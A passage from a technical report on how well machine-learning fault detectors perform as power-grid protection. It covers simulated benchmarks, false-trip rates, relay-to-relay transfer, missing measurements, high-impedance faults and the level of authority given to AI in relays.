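3. the measurements the model receives
4. the time it has to decide
5. the correct answers and which samples count
6. how training and test data are kept apart
7. the results to report, including failures under poor conditions and computing time

The researchers' own trial shows why such details matter. They used the known starting time of each simulated fault to select the data, but a relay in service has to detect the start itself. The main trial also assumed perfect measurements. When the researchers clipped the current signals to imitate an overloaded sensor, the error of the most accurate fault-locating model in that comparison more than doubled, while a less accurate model was less affected.

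A utility buying a relay could use the framework to fix the task and time limit before development starts, agree on test cases and pass marks with the supplier, and record the data and results for each model version. After retraining, that record would show which results belong to the old version. The researchers call the framework "not yet a deployment certificate". Certification would also need field recordings, tests on real hardware, and examples of harmless events that resemble faults, such as the current surge when a transformer is switched on. The framework sets no maximum failure rate, so the utility and its supplier would still have to agree on one.

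## How well do learned fault detectors perform when judged as protection?

In simulations, the best learned detectors catch almost every fault within a few milliseconds. There is much less evidence that they avoid false alarms during harmless events, or that they keep working when a utility moves them to another substation. Most of the detailed measurements come from one research group centred on the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany. Not all of the group's published results favour learned detectors, but nearly all of them depend on its own simulated faults.

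### Three detectors with almost the same score

*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest thing to a protection test. It reports tests of three learned detectors on PROTECT-90, the set of 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt system. Each simulation, or episode, lasts one second and contains one fault. Every 2.5 milliseconds, the detector uses the last 20 milliseconds of voltage and current from eight relay locations to determine whether a fault is present. The researchers call a positive result a trip, although the test involves no breaker. They scored each detector only on episodes excluded from its training.

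Two of the detectors use 304 quantities the researchers calculate from the waveforms, such as the peak current and the largest jump between neighbouring samples. Logistic regression multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient-boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. The third detector, a convolutional neural network, searches the raw waveforms for patterns.

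Each detector produces a score, and a score above a threshold counts as a trip. Such detectors are often compared by AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of faults caught against the share of fault-free windows that trip, for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen window with a fault scores higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. All three learned detectors had an AUC-ROC above 0.999.

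A relay has to run at one threshold. The researchers set each detector's threshold to miss as few fault windows as possible while allowing at most one false trip per 1,000 fault-free windows.

| Result | Boosted trees | Neural network | Logistic regression | Simple reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 0.99999 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 0.970 |
| Windows missed once the fault has developed | 0.007% | 0.008% | 1.99% | 38.3% |
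| Windows missed just as the fault starts | 2.1% | 10.8% | 29.3% | 99.97% |
| Median detection delay | 1.3 ms | 1.5 ms | 1.8 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Faults with no trip within 40 ms | 0% | 0% | 0.23% | 25.5% |
| Episodes with a false trip before the fault | 0.011% | 0.104% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Episodes with a false trip after the fault clears | 11.3% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 19.1% |

Logistic regression missed about 280 times as many windows as the boosted trees, although their AUC-ROC scores differ by only 0.0007. The scores are close because AUC-ROC covers every threshold, including those with false alarm rates that no utility would accept. Thresholds within the false alarm limit of one in 1,000 account for only a thousandth of the area under the curve, so a detector could miss every fault at those thresholds and still score 0.999.

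The 1.99 percent refers to windows, and far fewer whole faults went undetected. Logistic regression failed to trip within 40 milliseconds in only about one fault in 430. More often, it detected the fault but its signal dropped out while the fault was still present. This happened in 11.1 percent of episodes, compared with 0.31 percent for the boosted trees and 0.17 percent for the neural network. A drop-out does no harm once the breaker has received the trip command, but it could reset the timer of a delayed backup zone.

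The mix of faults in PROTECT-90 also makes logistic regression look better than it would in service. PROTECT-90 contains four types of fault in about equal numbers. Logistic regression does worst on single-phase-to-ground faults, missing 4.8 percent of windows. These make up about 70 percent of faults on real transmission lines, according to the American guide cited earlier. With that mix, logistic regression would miss roughly 3.5 to 4 percent of windows. The other two learned detectors miss no more than 0.02 percent for any type, so the mix hardly affects them.

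### Fast decisions, with some delays left out

The learned detectors' median delay was 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds. This can be shorter than the 2.5 milliseconds between decisions because a fault may start just before a decision. The boosted trees detected 95 percent of faults within 2.4 milliseconds. Most conventional relays need about 20 milliseconds for filtering alone, so learned detectors could save a lot of time.

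These figures don't include the time needed to filter and transmit the measurements, run the model and open the breaker. The detectors use data from three substations at once, so most of the data would have to be sent from one substation to another. ENTSO-E allows about 20 milliseconds for a signal between the two ends of a line, which would cancel the whole advantage. Running the model can also be slow. *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) reports a run time of 16.8 milliseconds for a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote. A detector that used only local measurements would avoid the communication delay, but the November study did not test one.

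Protection can also decide quickly without a learned model. *国网浙江电力升级电网"极速侦探"强化新型电网保护能力* (朱, 曹 and 胡, 2026), a report for the Chinese utility State Grid Zhejiang, describes a line protection device that decides within 5 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 40 for conventional protection. It runs on a 220-kilovolt project in Hangzhou and uses measurements from only one end of the line. Its algorithm detects the characteristic response of power electronics to a fault. The utility does not describe it as AI.

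Very fast decisions also call for caution for another reason. A window that ends 1.3 milliseconds after a fault starts still contains almost 19 milliseconds of healthy waveform, so the model has to detect the fault from the abrupt change at the end. Switching a line or energising a transformer also causes abrupt changes, and PROTECT-90 contains neither. Oelhaf and colleagues want separate tests on such events, because the inputs to the boosted trees and logistic regression include sample-to-sample jumps and high-frequency energy. Until someone runs those tests, it is unclear whether the fast detections are responses to faults or to any sudden change.

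### False trips after the fault has cleared

Because the data include no harmless disturbances, the study could count false trips only before each fault and after it had cleared. The learned detectors tripped falsely after clearing in 11.3 to 16.8 percent of episodes, although they misclassified only 0.12 to 0.16 percent of individual windows. Each episode contains several hundred windows, so a small error rate per window leads to a much larger one per episode.

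The likely cause is the unsettled voltage and current that follow a fault. In the simulation, the fault disappears and the line stays in service. On a real grid, the relay would already have opened the breaker, so another signal from the same relay might change nothing. But neighbouring lines go through the same disturbance while still carrying load, and a false trip there would remove a healthy line just after the grid had lost another. The study can't show how often this would happen, because its detectors report only that there is a fault somewhere on the simulated system, not which line it is on.

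The limit of one false trip per 1,000 windows is also looser than it sounds. A detector that makes 400 decisions a second could trip falsely every 2.5 seconds, on average, and still meet it. The researchers therefore tried stricter limits as well:

| False trips allowed | Boosted trees: windows missed | Neural network: windows missed | Logistic regression: windows missed | Episodes with a false trip after clearing |
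|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.007% | 0.008% | 1.99% | 11.3–16.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.195% | 0.039% | 16.1% | 1.6–2.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 45.9% | 0.2–0.3% |

This is the trade-off between security and dependability. At the strictest limit, even the boosted trees miss 1.6 percent of fault windows, and that limit would still allow one false trip every four minutes on average. A utility that wanted years between false trips would need a far stricter threshold, and this data set is too small to show how many faults the detectors would then miss.

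### A rough estimate of false trips per day

Before the fault, false trips were rare. The boosted trees produced at least one in 0.011 percent of episodes, or about one of the 9,022. For a rough extrapolation, treat each episode as a one-second trial. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the expected number of false trips is:

86,400 × 0.00011 ≈ 9.5

The boosted trees would produce nine or ten false trips a day. By the same calculation, the neural network would produce about 90 a day and logistic regression three or four. At the Chinese fault rate cited earlier, a 100-kilometre line has a fault about once every three years, so the boosted trees would produce roughly 10,000 false trips for every real fault.

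This estimate is crude because it rests on about one event in each of only three passes through the data. One event more or less would change it a great deal, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Even a detector with no false trips in 9,022 one-second trials could average up to 29 a day, by the 3/n calculation in the previous section.

*PROTECT-90* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) also starts each fault between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds into the episode, so the detector has only about a third of a second, rather than a full second, in which to trip falsely. Correcting for this would roughly triple the estimate. It would probably rise further on a real grid, because the simulation assumes ideal sensors and includes no other events before the fault.

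A persistence check, which requires several consecutive windows to agree before a relay trips, would reduce false trips, but the November study scored each window separately. Requiring three windows in a row would add 5 milliseconds to the decision. The check might remove most of the false trips or very few, because neighbouring windows share seven-eighths of their data and are likely to be wrong together.

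Utilities could measure a detector's false-trip rate instead of guessing it, at little risk, by running the detector without connecting it to the breakers. About three line-years without a false trip would show with 95 percent confidence that the detector averages less than one per line per year. A detector monitoring 100 lines could collect that much experience in 11 days. It would have to run much longer to cover storms, seasonal loads and rare switching operations, but utilities wouldn't have to wait decades for faults, so the main obstacle is access to live measurements.

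### Why the reference detector does not stand for a relay

The simple reference detector in the November study did much worse than the learned ones. It missed 38 percent of windows in developed faults and failed to trip within 40 milliseconds in a quarter of cases. The reference is not a complete relay, so this result does not prove that learned detectors outperform conventional protection.

The reference measures only how unevenly the three phases carry current, using zero-sequence and negative-sequence current. A fault from one phase to ground makes the currents very uneven, and the reference missed only 7.4 percent of those windows. Balanced three-phase faults, which threaten stability most, raise all three currents equally. That leaves the reference almost nothing to measure, and it missed 98.6 percent of those windows.

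The reference also uses one threshold for all eight locations, which the researchers chose by the same statistical procedure as for the learned models. On a real line, an engineer would calculate settings for each relay. The reference ignores voltage, so it cannot estimate the distance to a fault as a distance relay does, and it doesn't compare the currents at the two ends of a line as a differential relay does. Both types of relay can detect three-phase faults. Oelhaf and colleagues describe the reference as "deliberately limited" and call for tests against complete protection functions. The study does not compare the boosted trees with a properly set distance or differential relay on the same faults, which a utility would want to see.

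The faults are also fairly easy to detect. Their resistance ranges from 0.1 to 10 ohms, and the learned detectors made most of their errors at the upper end of that range. A fault caused by a wire lying on dry ground can have a resistance of thousands of ohms.

### What happens when a model moves to another relay

The PROTECT-90 detectors receive measurements from the whole simulated system, but a relay often has only its own. In October 2026, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues tested whether a model trained on one relay's measurements would work at another (*Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*). They simulated a 110-kilovolt grid with three substations and eight line relays, trained a separate neural network for each relay, and then ran every network at all eight locations. They set each network's threshold at its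 original relay and kept it unchanged at the other seven.

The networks raised false alarms in 8.8 percent of fault-free windows at the original relay and in an average of 34.1 percent at other relays. The share of fault windows they missed fell from 39.9 percent at the original relay to 31.8 percent at the others, so they were more likely to report a fault at the other relays whether or not there was one.

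The usual summary score barely registered the change. The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of faults that the detector catches:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of fault windows caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of fault windows missed. About 68 of every 100 test windows contained a fault. At its original relay, a typical network caught 41 of them, missed 27 and raised 3 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.73. After the move, it caught 46, missed 22 and raised 11 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.74. The study's average F1 scores were 0.730 and 0.734. The extra faults caught and the extra false alarms nearly cancel out in the formula, but they have very different consequences on a grid.

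The results depended strongly on where the relay was. Moving a network to another relay in the same substation hardly raised the false alarm rate, which averaged 9.6 percent. Networks from the middle substation, where all four lines meet, had an average false alarm rate of 67 percent at the outer substations. In the worst pairing of each run, the network flagged about 91 percent of fault-free windows on average. The networks seem to have partly learned what normal operation looks like at one place.

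The study used a simple baseline network, and the researchers warn against applying the size of the effect to other designs. Even at its original relay, the network missed about 40 percent of fault windows. The study also did not test selective tripping, in which a relay trips only for faults on its own line. It counted "fault" as the correct answer whenever there was a fault anywhere on the simulated grid, including faults for which that relay should not trip.

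Conventional relays also need new settings for each line, so a fair comparison would let engineers retune or retrain the network at each location. The result still matters to a vendor that hopes to sell one trained model for every substation, because the model could score well on average and still cause many relays to trip on normal load.

### Transfer to other grids

A broader test, in *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026), gives learned detectors more support. The paper compares models on four simulated grids, from 20 to 345 kilovolts, and reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fault windows correctly flagged and the share of fault-free windows correctly left alone. A detector that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

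The researchers trained neural networks on randomly generated grids and tested them on grids kept out of training. In most cases, the networks scored 0.87 to 0.98 without further training, and 0.95 to 0.99 after some training on the new grid. This is good evidence that fault detection can carry over between grids. The networks did best with measurements from both ends of the line. With measurements from only one end, the scores of networks trained at 345 kilovolts fell to about 0.5 on the lower-voltage grids.

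Locating the fault was much harder. With measurements from one end of the line and no further training, the average error was 27 to 34 percent of the line's length, about the same as always guessing the average position. A model that can detect a fault but not locate it would need another device to select which breaker to open.

The benchmark also includes a single overcurrent threshold as a conventional detector. The researchers compared it with the learned model that had done best in validation, keeping the grid the same but changing the operating conditions and the pattern of faults. On a simple double-line grid, the threshold scored 0.916 and the learned model 0.499. On a larger 345-kilovolt grid, the scores were 0.914 and 0.886.

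In the first case, the learned model was a random forest that had begun to flag almost every window as a fault, a problem that was not apparent from its validation score. The comparison shows that a utility could choose a model for its good test results and then have it fail when conditions change. It does not prove that overcurrent protection is better in general, because on the same grid, a neural network with measurements from both ends of the line scored about 0.99 under the changed conditions.

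Even under familiar conditions, the selected models missed 19 to 26 percent of fault windows on two of the four grids, far more than in PROTECT-90. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the benchmark counts a 50-millisecond window as faulty even if the fault occupies only a small part of it. The benchmark also includes more kinds of fault. As in PROTECT-90, the detection test leaves out harmless switching, so none of these scores measure how often a model would trip during such switching.

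### When measurements are missing

Sensors fail and communication links drop data, so a protection model has to cope with incomplete measurements. The results are encouraging for detecting whether there is a fault at all. In their 2025 study, Oelhaf and colleagues trained a random forest on 4,000 simulated three-phase faults and removed different parts of the data. Its F1 score was 0.9998 with complete measurements and at least 0.998 when they removed all the voltages or all the currents. The score hardly changed when they removed one relay, one phase or an entire substation, or when they kept only one sample in 50.

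Communication gaps of up to 40 milliseconds lowered the score by less than one percent. A 45-millisecond gap lowered it to 0.672 because the model received only the first 5 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond window and so had almost no recent data.

The same study also tested whether the model could identify the faulty line, which matters more than detection for choosing which breaker to open. The F1 score was 0.997 with complete data but fell to 0.443 without current measurements. Three-phase short circuits are easy to detect because the disturbance reaches the whole simulated grid. They make up only about 5 percent of faults on real lines, so the detection scores may not hold for weaker, more common faults.

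A follow-up covers more kinds of fault but not the decision to trip. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, used 9,023 simulated faults to test neural networks that identify the type of fault and its position:

| Measurements available | F1 score for fault type | Average position error, as share of line length |
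|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 | 7.8% |
| No currents | 0.99 | 13.4% |
| No voltages | 0.99 | 20.6% |
| One phase missing | 0.85–0.87 | about 9.8% |

Losing all the data from the middle substation doubled the position error to 15.9 percent. The networks performed almost as well at 400 samples per second as at 6,400, but at 100 the position error nearly doubled.

For comparison, the instantaneous zone of a distance relay usually stops 10 to 20 percent short of the far end of the line to allow for errors. An average error of 7.8 percent would use much of that margin, and 20.6 percent would exceed it. Distance relays need voltage measurements too, and they normally include logic that blocks the distance function when a voltage signal disappears. A learned model would need a similar check.

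Neither study makes clear whether the researchers retrained the models for each kind of missing data. If they did, the results show which measurements a designer could leave out. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a sensor fails during a storm, because a model in service would suddenly lose measurements, such as voltages, that it had been trained to use.

### A test on real disturbance recordings

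Real recordings contain the harmless events that the simulations leave out. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, ran a detector on 12,053 recordings from the French 90-kilovolt grid. The detector looks for signs such as a rise in current, a drop in voltage and an imbalance between the phases, and it ignores some patterns typical of switching. It uses fixed rules and no training, so the study shows how difficult real data are but not how well a learned model would handle them.

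The recordings came without labels, so the researchers reviewed 300 of them by hand. The detector had found 96.6 percent of the faults, compared with only 39.7 percent for a simple rule based on how quickly the current changes. But about one in five of its detections was false, and it correctly reported nothing in only 76 percent of the cases without a fault. Most of the false detections came from switching and other brief events that resemble faults.

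The detector reported a fault in 49.4 percent of all recordings in the archive. Its median timing error was 4.2 milliseconds, and the researchers accepted errors of up to 40 milliseconds. They built it to sort recordings for later study, and it is accurate enough for that, but a relay would have to meet a stricter standard.

The review may have slightly favoured the detector because the reviewers saw its estimate alongside the waveforms. The researchers also chose many of the 300 recordings to cover each part of the detector's logic, so the percentages may not match those for the whole archive.

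A learned model might distinguish switching from faults better than these rules do if its training included enough examples of both. The French archive would be a natural place to try this because it has the same voltage and sampling rate as PROTECT-90, but someone would first have to label many more recordings. The November study did not run its three detectors on the archive's recordings.

### How much of the literature rests on simulation

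The Erlangen group's reliance on simulation is typical of the field. Only 16 percent of the 119 studies in the 2025 scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues used real-world data. The review, which covers work published mostly from 2020 to 2024, also found that 82.5 percent of the studies did not make their data available to other researchers, so their results are hard for others to check.

Many of the studies report near-perfect accuracy, but 23.5 percent give no measure of performance beyond general statements of accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare, because if one time window in 1,000 contains a fault, a detector that never trips is 99.9 percent accurate. The review also found few tests with noisy measurements and hardly any with missing ones. Of 19 studies on locating faults in transmission grids, only one tested with real hardware in the loop.

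Some studies instead use recordings from real grids, which are more realistic than simulations. The review describes a neural network trained on fewer than 200 real events recorded on the Finnish grid. Even 200 trials without an error would only support an upper bound of about one failure in 67 trials. Other studies used recordings from a 230-kilovolt substation and a 20-kilovolt network.

One of the more promising results combines a learned model with an ordinary relay. Tran, whose work the review summarises, trained a small neural network on 2,136 simulated faults on a line in Vietnam to correct a distance relay's estimate of the fault's position. In a replay through a commercial relay, the average error fell from 0.92 to 0.42 percent of the line's length, a reduction of about 600 metres on a 118.5-kilometre line. This would help a repair crew find the fault, and the network does not have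 to make the trip decision.

### Field trials and wires on the ground

Published field results for learned detectors are hard to find, especially on transmission lines. The commercial model mentioned earlier only checks whether an arc has gone out before a line recloses. Most current field work concerns high-impedance faults on distribution lines, such as a broken wire on dry ground or a branch touching a conductor. Ordinary overcurrent relays often miss these faults, so a learned detector could be useful even if it made more errors than a distance relay does on an ordinary short circuit.

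*AI Could Snuff Out Wildfires One Power Line at a Time* (Bersine, 2025) describes a fault detection project by NREL and the equipment maker Eaton. Eaton staged downed-wire tests with different ground surfaces, moisture levels and tree species. NREL used the results and field data from several utilities to simulate many more faults, then trained a group of neural networks on them. NREL calls the tool "all but ready for real power systems", but the article gives no error rates from a live grid. It presents the tool as a way to send crews to a fault sooner, so the tool is advisory AI.

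T&D World's *How Utilities Are Using AI and Advanced Sensors to Prevent Wildfires* mentions pilot deployments of a learned detector that is also meant to disconnect hazardous faults. The detector was more than 90 percent accurate in simulations based on real grid data, but that figure alone does not separate missed faults from false trips.

Idaho National Laboratory's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* (2026) gives AI-assisted fault detection a technology readiness level of 7 out of 9, which usually means that someone has demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's name for AI.) The laboratory's Cognito catalogue still classes AI that acts on faults by itself as a future technology. The ratings are compatible because detecting a fault or a failing component and warning a person is much easier than tripping a breaker without approval.

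The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories are developing high-impedance fault detection that could run in relays or on separate computers. The DTECH conference programme *AI-Driven Wildfire Detection and Prevention* (2026) presents AI as well suited to the task because it can recognise weak and irregular patterns, but gives no test results.

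Engineers from the two companies had already shown why field results are needed. *New Revealing of High-Impedance Fault Testing on Normally Loaded Distribution Feeders* (Fitzgerald, Tuccillo and colleagues, 2025) describes 22 faults they staged on two distribution lines while the lines were serving customers. The tests did not evaluate a learned detector, but they produced the kind of data that one would have to handle.

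Many of the faults developed slowly. Most of the freshly cut branches took 10 to 20 minutes to draw enough current to trip the test equipment. One branch began to burn while drawing only a quarter of an ampere, far less than a household appliance can use. A mossy oak branch drew a hundredth of an ampere for almost 24 minutes. In other tests, a wire lay still on the ground and arced steadily, although some detection methods are based on the assumption that a fallen wire bounces and arcs irregularly.

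A detector trained on laboratory faults could miss all of these patterns. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that laboratory tests often lack customer load and a realistic path through the earth, and that ordinary current sensors are imprecise at such low currents. They conclude that existing detection methods, including machine learning, "need much more real-world testing". They installed a computer at the substation that records both lines continuously for weeks and can run new algorithms on the live data. A learned detector could run on similar equipment, and engineers could count its false alarms before connecting it to a breaker.

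## What is the case for using AI inside protection?

Engineers set relays assuming that a fault draws a large current, from a known direction, on a network whose layout they have studied. Solar, wind and battery plants make that assumption less reliable, and it has never held for a live wire on dry ground. These are good reasons to change how some protection works, but not always to use AI, because a better fixed rule would sometimes be enough.

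### Faults fed by inverters

The heavy spinning generator in a conventional power plant can push five or more times its rated current into a short circuit. The inverters of solar, wind and battery plants would overheat at such currents, so their controls limit the current. Slane and Mate (2026), in *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid*, say that an inverter's surge is twice its rated current or less. They call this low current a primary reason why protection fails to respond to some faults.

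Suppose a district normally draws power from the main grid but can separate from it in a storm and run on its own solar panels and batteries. The overcurrent relay on its main line has a current setting of 400 amperes and a time multiplier of 0.1, and the local inverters have a combined rating of 300 amperes. The formula given earlier for the standard inverse curve produces these trip times:

| What feeds the fault | Fault current | Trip time |
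|---|---|---|
| Main grid | 4,000 A | 0.30 s |
| Spinning generators rated at 300 A, at five times rating | 1,500 A | 0.52 s |
| Inverters at twice their rating | 600 A | 1.7 s |
| Inverters at 1.4 times their rating | 420 A | 14 s |
| The same, with a tenth of the inverters out of service | 378 A | Never |

The factor of 1.4 comes from *Adaptive Protection and Control for High Penetration PV and Grid Resilience* (Reno, Jimenez-Aparicio and colleagues, 2024), which used it in simulations at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. At that level, the relay is so slow that the line could burn through before the relay acts, and losing a few inverters makes the relay useless.

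An engineer could lower the current setting to 330 amperes and halve the multiplier. The relay would then clear the 420-ampere fault in about 1.4 seconds. But once the district reconnects to the main grid, an evening load of 350 amperes would trip the healthy line in about six seconds. No single pair of settings works well in both conditions.

Inverters also change the pattern of the current. When a fault involves one or two phases, a spinning generator supplies very uneven currents, and many relays use this unevenness to identify the faulty phase or the direction of the fault. An inverter's software may keep its currents almost balanced. According to Slane and Mate, relays that don't account for this may misidentify the fault or fail to trip.

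Slane and Mate accept that traditional protection can remain adequate where inverters supply a small share of the power. The difficulty is greatest in small grids that can run alone and in areas where most of the nearby power plants with spinning generators have closed.

### Reversed flows and changed layouts

Power on distribution lines used to flow outwards from the substation, so a large current at the start of a line meant a fault further along it. With enough solar panels on the line, current can flow back towards the substation and feed a fault on a neighbouring line. A relay that measures only the size of the current may then disconnect the healthy line, an error engineers call sympathetic tripping.

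Switching can also disrupt the order in which relays trip. Reno and colleagues simulated a test grid on which operators had rerouted power through a different tie line, reversing the flow in one section. When a fault followed, a more distant relay tripped before the nearest one and cut off customers who should have kept their supply. With settings recalculated for the new layout, the nearest relay tripped first.

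Learned models would still need updates. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) warns that a model trained for an area without power plants may need retraining once someone connects solar panels or batteries there.

### A live wire on dry ground

The case for pattern recognition is stronger when a fault draws very little current. On a 13-kilovolt distribution line, the phase-to-ground voltage is about 7,500 volts. If the wire falls on dry soil with a resistance of 1,000 ohms, the fault current is about 7.5 amperes. On a line that carries 300 amperes of load, an overcurrent relay can't distinguish that current from an ordinary increase in load, such as people switching on ovens.

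Many lines also have a more sensitive relay that measures the imbalance between the phases, but customers never load the phases equally. If the normal imbalance reaches 30 amperes, the threshold has to be higher than that, so the relay would miss the 7.5-ampere fault. A threshold of 7 amperes would catch the fallen wire but also disconnect the line every day. No fixed current threshold can separate faulty lines from healthy ones, because their currents overlap.

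The shape of the current contains more information than its size. An arc to the ground goes out and restarts as the alternating voltage passes through zero. This distorts the waveform, and the distortion changes as the soil dries or the wire moves. A learned model can combine many such features over several seconds. PSRC describes a project at New York State Electric & Gas that did this in 1991. Its neural network used 80 samples of each phase current per cycle, and its developers trained it on more than 300 data sets, typically ten seconds long, made from field recordings and combinations of them. In one test, with a wire lying on ice, the network's output was almost the same for the faulty and the healthy line until the developers added the signal's rate of change as an input.

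More recent results look excellent but come from easier conditions. In *Recurrence Plot and Change Quantile-based Deep Supervised and Semi-supervised Protection* (2025), a learned scheme for lines connected to solar plants correctly separated all 370 simulated high-impedance faults from switching events. The simulated resistances ranged from 50 to 300 ohms, but faults on dry ground can have resistances of thousands of ohms. Even for faults like the simulated ones, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in 120, because only 370 were tested.

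A model also has more time to act on high-impedance faults than on other protection tasks. A 7.5-ampere fault endangers people and dry vegetation nearby, but it doesn't threaten the stability of the grid, and PSRC notes that such faults rarely damage the utility's equipment. A model could therefore wait a few seconds for confirmation. A wrong trip would usually disconnect one distribution line rather than a major transmission route. Waiting for a person's approval could still be too slow if a wire has fallen across a pavement.

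This combination makes high-impedance faults the best candidate for AI that trips a breaker, but progress has been slow. PSRC still listed the application as "emerging" in 2023, 32 years after the New York project, which suggests that recognising the pattern reliably on thousands of different lines is much harder than recognising it in a demonstration.

### How much authority to give the AI

AI can enter protection without taking over the trip decision. The table lists five possible roles in order of increasing authority.

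| Role | What limits the harm of an error | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse events afterwards | An engineer reviews the result | The engineer overlooks a bad setting or corrects a good one |
| Propose settings | An engineer checks and tests them first | An unnoticed error stays in the relay for years |
| Choose among approved groups of settings | Engineers have tested every group | The right group for one layout is wrong for another |
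| Block or confirm a relay's trip | The AI cannot trip the breaker by itself | It blocks a trip during a real fault |
| Trip alone | A conventional relay can clear faults that it misses | The conventional relay cannot prevent its wrong trips |

### Analysing events and proposing settings

Utilities usually notice quickly when a relay fails to trip, because a backup has to clear the fault. A wrong trip is harder to recognise at the time. PSRC describes a classifier that would check measurements from across the grid for signs of a fault whenever a relay trips. If it found none, it would flag a possible misoperation for engineers to investigate.

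Good examples for training such a tool are scarce. Its developers had 1,013 recorded disturbances from a utility in the south-western United States, but the utility's log identified only 84. They sorted the recordings into 19 groups by similarity and used their own expertise to label the groups that the log did not explain. Then they trained classifiers on 3,495 simulated events and tested them on 81 real ones. A mistake in this role wastes some of an engineer's time, so a utility can tolerate a fairly high error rate.

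Southern California Edison's AWARE combines machine learning with physical models to find small irregularities in waveforms and predict equipment failures. INL presents it as a tool for planning maintenance, so it too gives people information and does not operate breakers.

Settings are a natural target for AI because engineers' mistakes with them cause so many wrong trips. PSRC reports a case from Colombia, where a relay on a 115-kilovolt line failed to trip for a fault at the neighbouring substation and part of the grid blacked out. The utility found that its protection study had used the wrong length for the line, which was only 6 kilometres long. A line that short has little impedance, which makes it hard for a distance relay to tell near faults from far ones, and this relay had no communication link to the other end.

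The utility used a program that tries many combinations of settings, simulates faults for each, and keeps improving the best ones. It awards points for correct trips and penalises missed, late and unwanted ones. The engineer chooses how much weight to give dependability and security. After 22 rounds, the program had shortened the instantaneous zone from 86 to 71 percent of the line and raised the performance score from 27.8 to 50.2 percent.

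The engineers then found that the relay would still trip instantly for some faults at the far substation. They accepted the proposed reaches but added a delay of 100 milliseconds to the instantaneous zone. This shows how review limits the harm of a flawed proposal. The program is AI only in the broad sense, because it searches by trial and error without a trained model. A score of 50 percent suggests that the real problem was the equipment, and that a communication link might have helped more than any choice of settings.

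### Settings that change with the grid

Adaptive protection changes a relay's settings as grid conditions change. In the simplest form, engineers calculate several groups of settings beforehand and store them in the relay. *A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid* (2023) proposes preparing the groups by simulating many random faults. A central controller switches the relay between groups when the grid's layout or available generation changes, but the relay still uses its own measurements to determine when to trip.

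The district in the earlier example would need two groups, one for normal operation and one for running alone. Each group is approved in advance but is safe only in its own conditions. If the controller failed to switch groups when the district separated, a fault could last 14 seconds or more, and if it failed to switch back, ordinary load could cause an outage. In this simple case, a one-line fixed rule can choose the right group from the position of the breaker that connects the district to the main grid. AI is more useful when such signals are missing or when there are too many layouts to prepare for.

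Reno and colleagues built a system that recalculates relay settings as grid conditions change. It receives measurements from the relays ten times a second and checks whether the switches, solar output or load have changed. If so, it updates a model of the grid, simulates faults, and searches for the settings that give the fastest trips while keeping a time gap between each relay and its backup. In a laboratory test with five commercial relays and five simulated ones, the process took about a minute, and the system wrote the new settings into the relays itself. During that minute, the relays would respond to a fault using their old settings.

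A person would struggle to approve updates at this pace. In a year-long simulation of a smaller grid, the system issued 7,367 updates, or about 20 a day, not counting the changes it skipped as unnecessary. Engineers could not repeat a full coordination study for each one. They could instead set upper and lower limits, require the software to simulate faults with the new settings before sending them, and have the relay return to an approved settings group if a check fails. Like the Colombian program, this system uses search and a physical model of the grid, not a learned model.

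The Sandia team did use a learned model for the case in which communication fails. Each relay then predicted its own settings from the time and its local measurements. The researchers checked the coordination between relays over the last 39 days of a simulated year:

| Result of 3,340 checks | Fixed settings | Predicted settings | Settings from the central system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays trip in the wrong order | 254 | 19 | 0 |
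| Right order, but a gap of less than 0.25 s | 365 | 504 | 157 |
| Adequate gap | 2,721 | 2,817 | 3,183 |

The predictions removed most of the outright errors but left more relays with too little margin. The comparison somewhat favours the predictions, because the alternative was one fixed group of settings. A utility would want to know how they compare with three or four approved groups and a simple rule for choosing among them.

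### A veto or a second way to trip

With more authority, a model could block a conventional relay's trip, or trip the breaker when the relay does nothing. The trade-off is the same as with two relays, but it is steeper when the model is less accurate than the relay. Suppose a relay misses 2 faults in 1,000 and trips wrongly in 20 of 1,000 harmless disturbances, while a model misses 10 and trips wrongly in 100. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows:

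| Arrangement | Faults missed per 1,000 | Wrong trips per 1,000 harmless disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | 2 | 20 |
| Relay trips only if the model agrees | 12 | 2 |
| Relay or model can trip | 0.02 | 118 |

Letting this mediocre model veto the relay's trips would prevent nine out of ten wrong trips, but the system would miss six times as many faults. Letting the model trip the breaker on its own would almost eliminate missed faults but cause nearly six times as many wrong trips. Real results would be less extreme, because the relay and the model would often be wrong at the same time.

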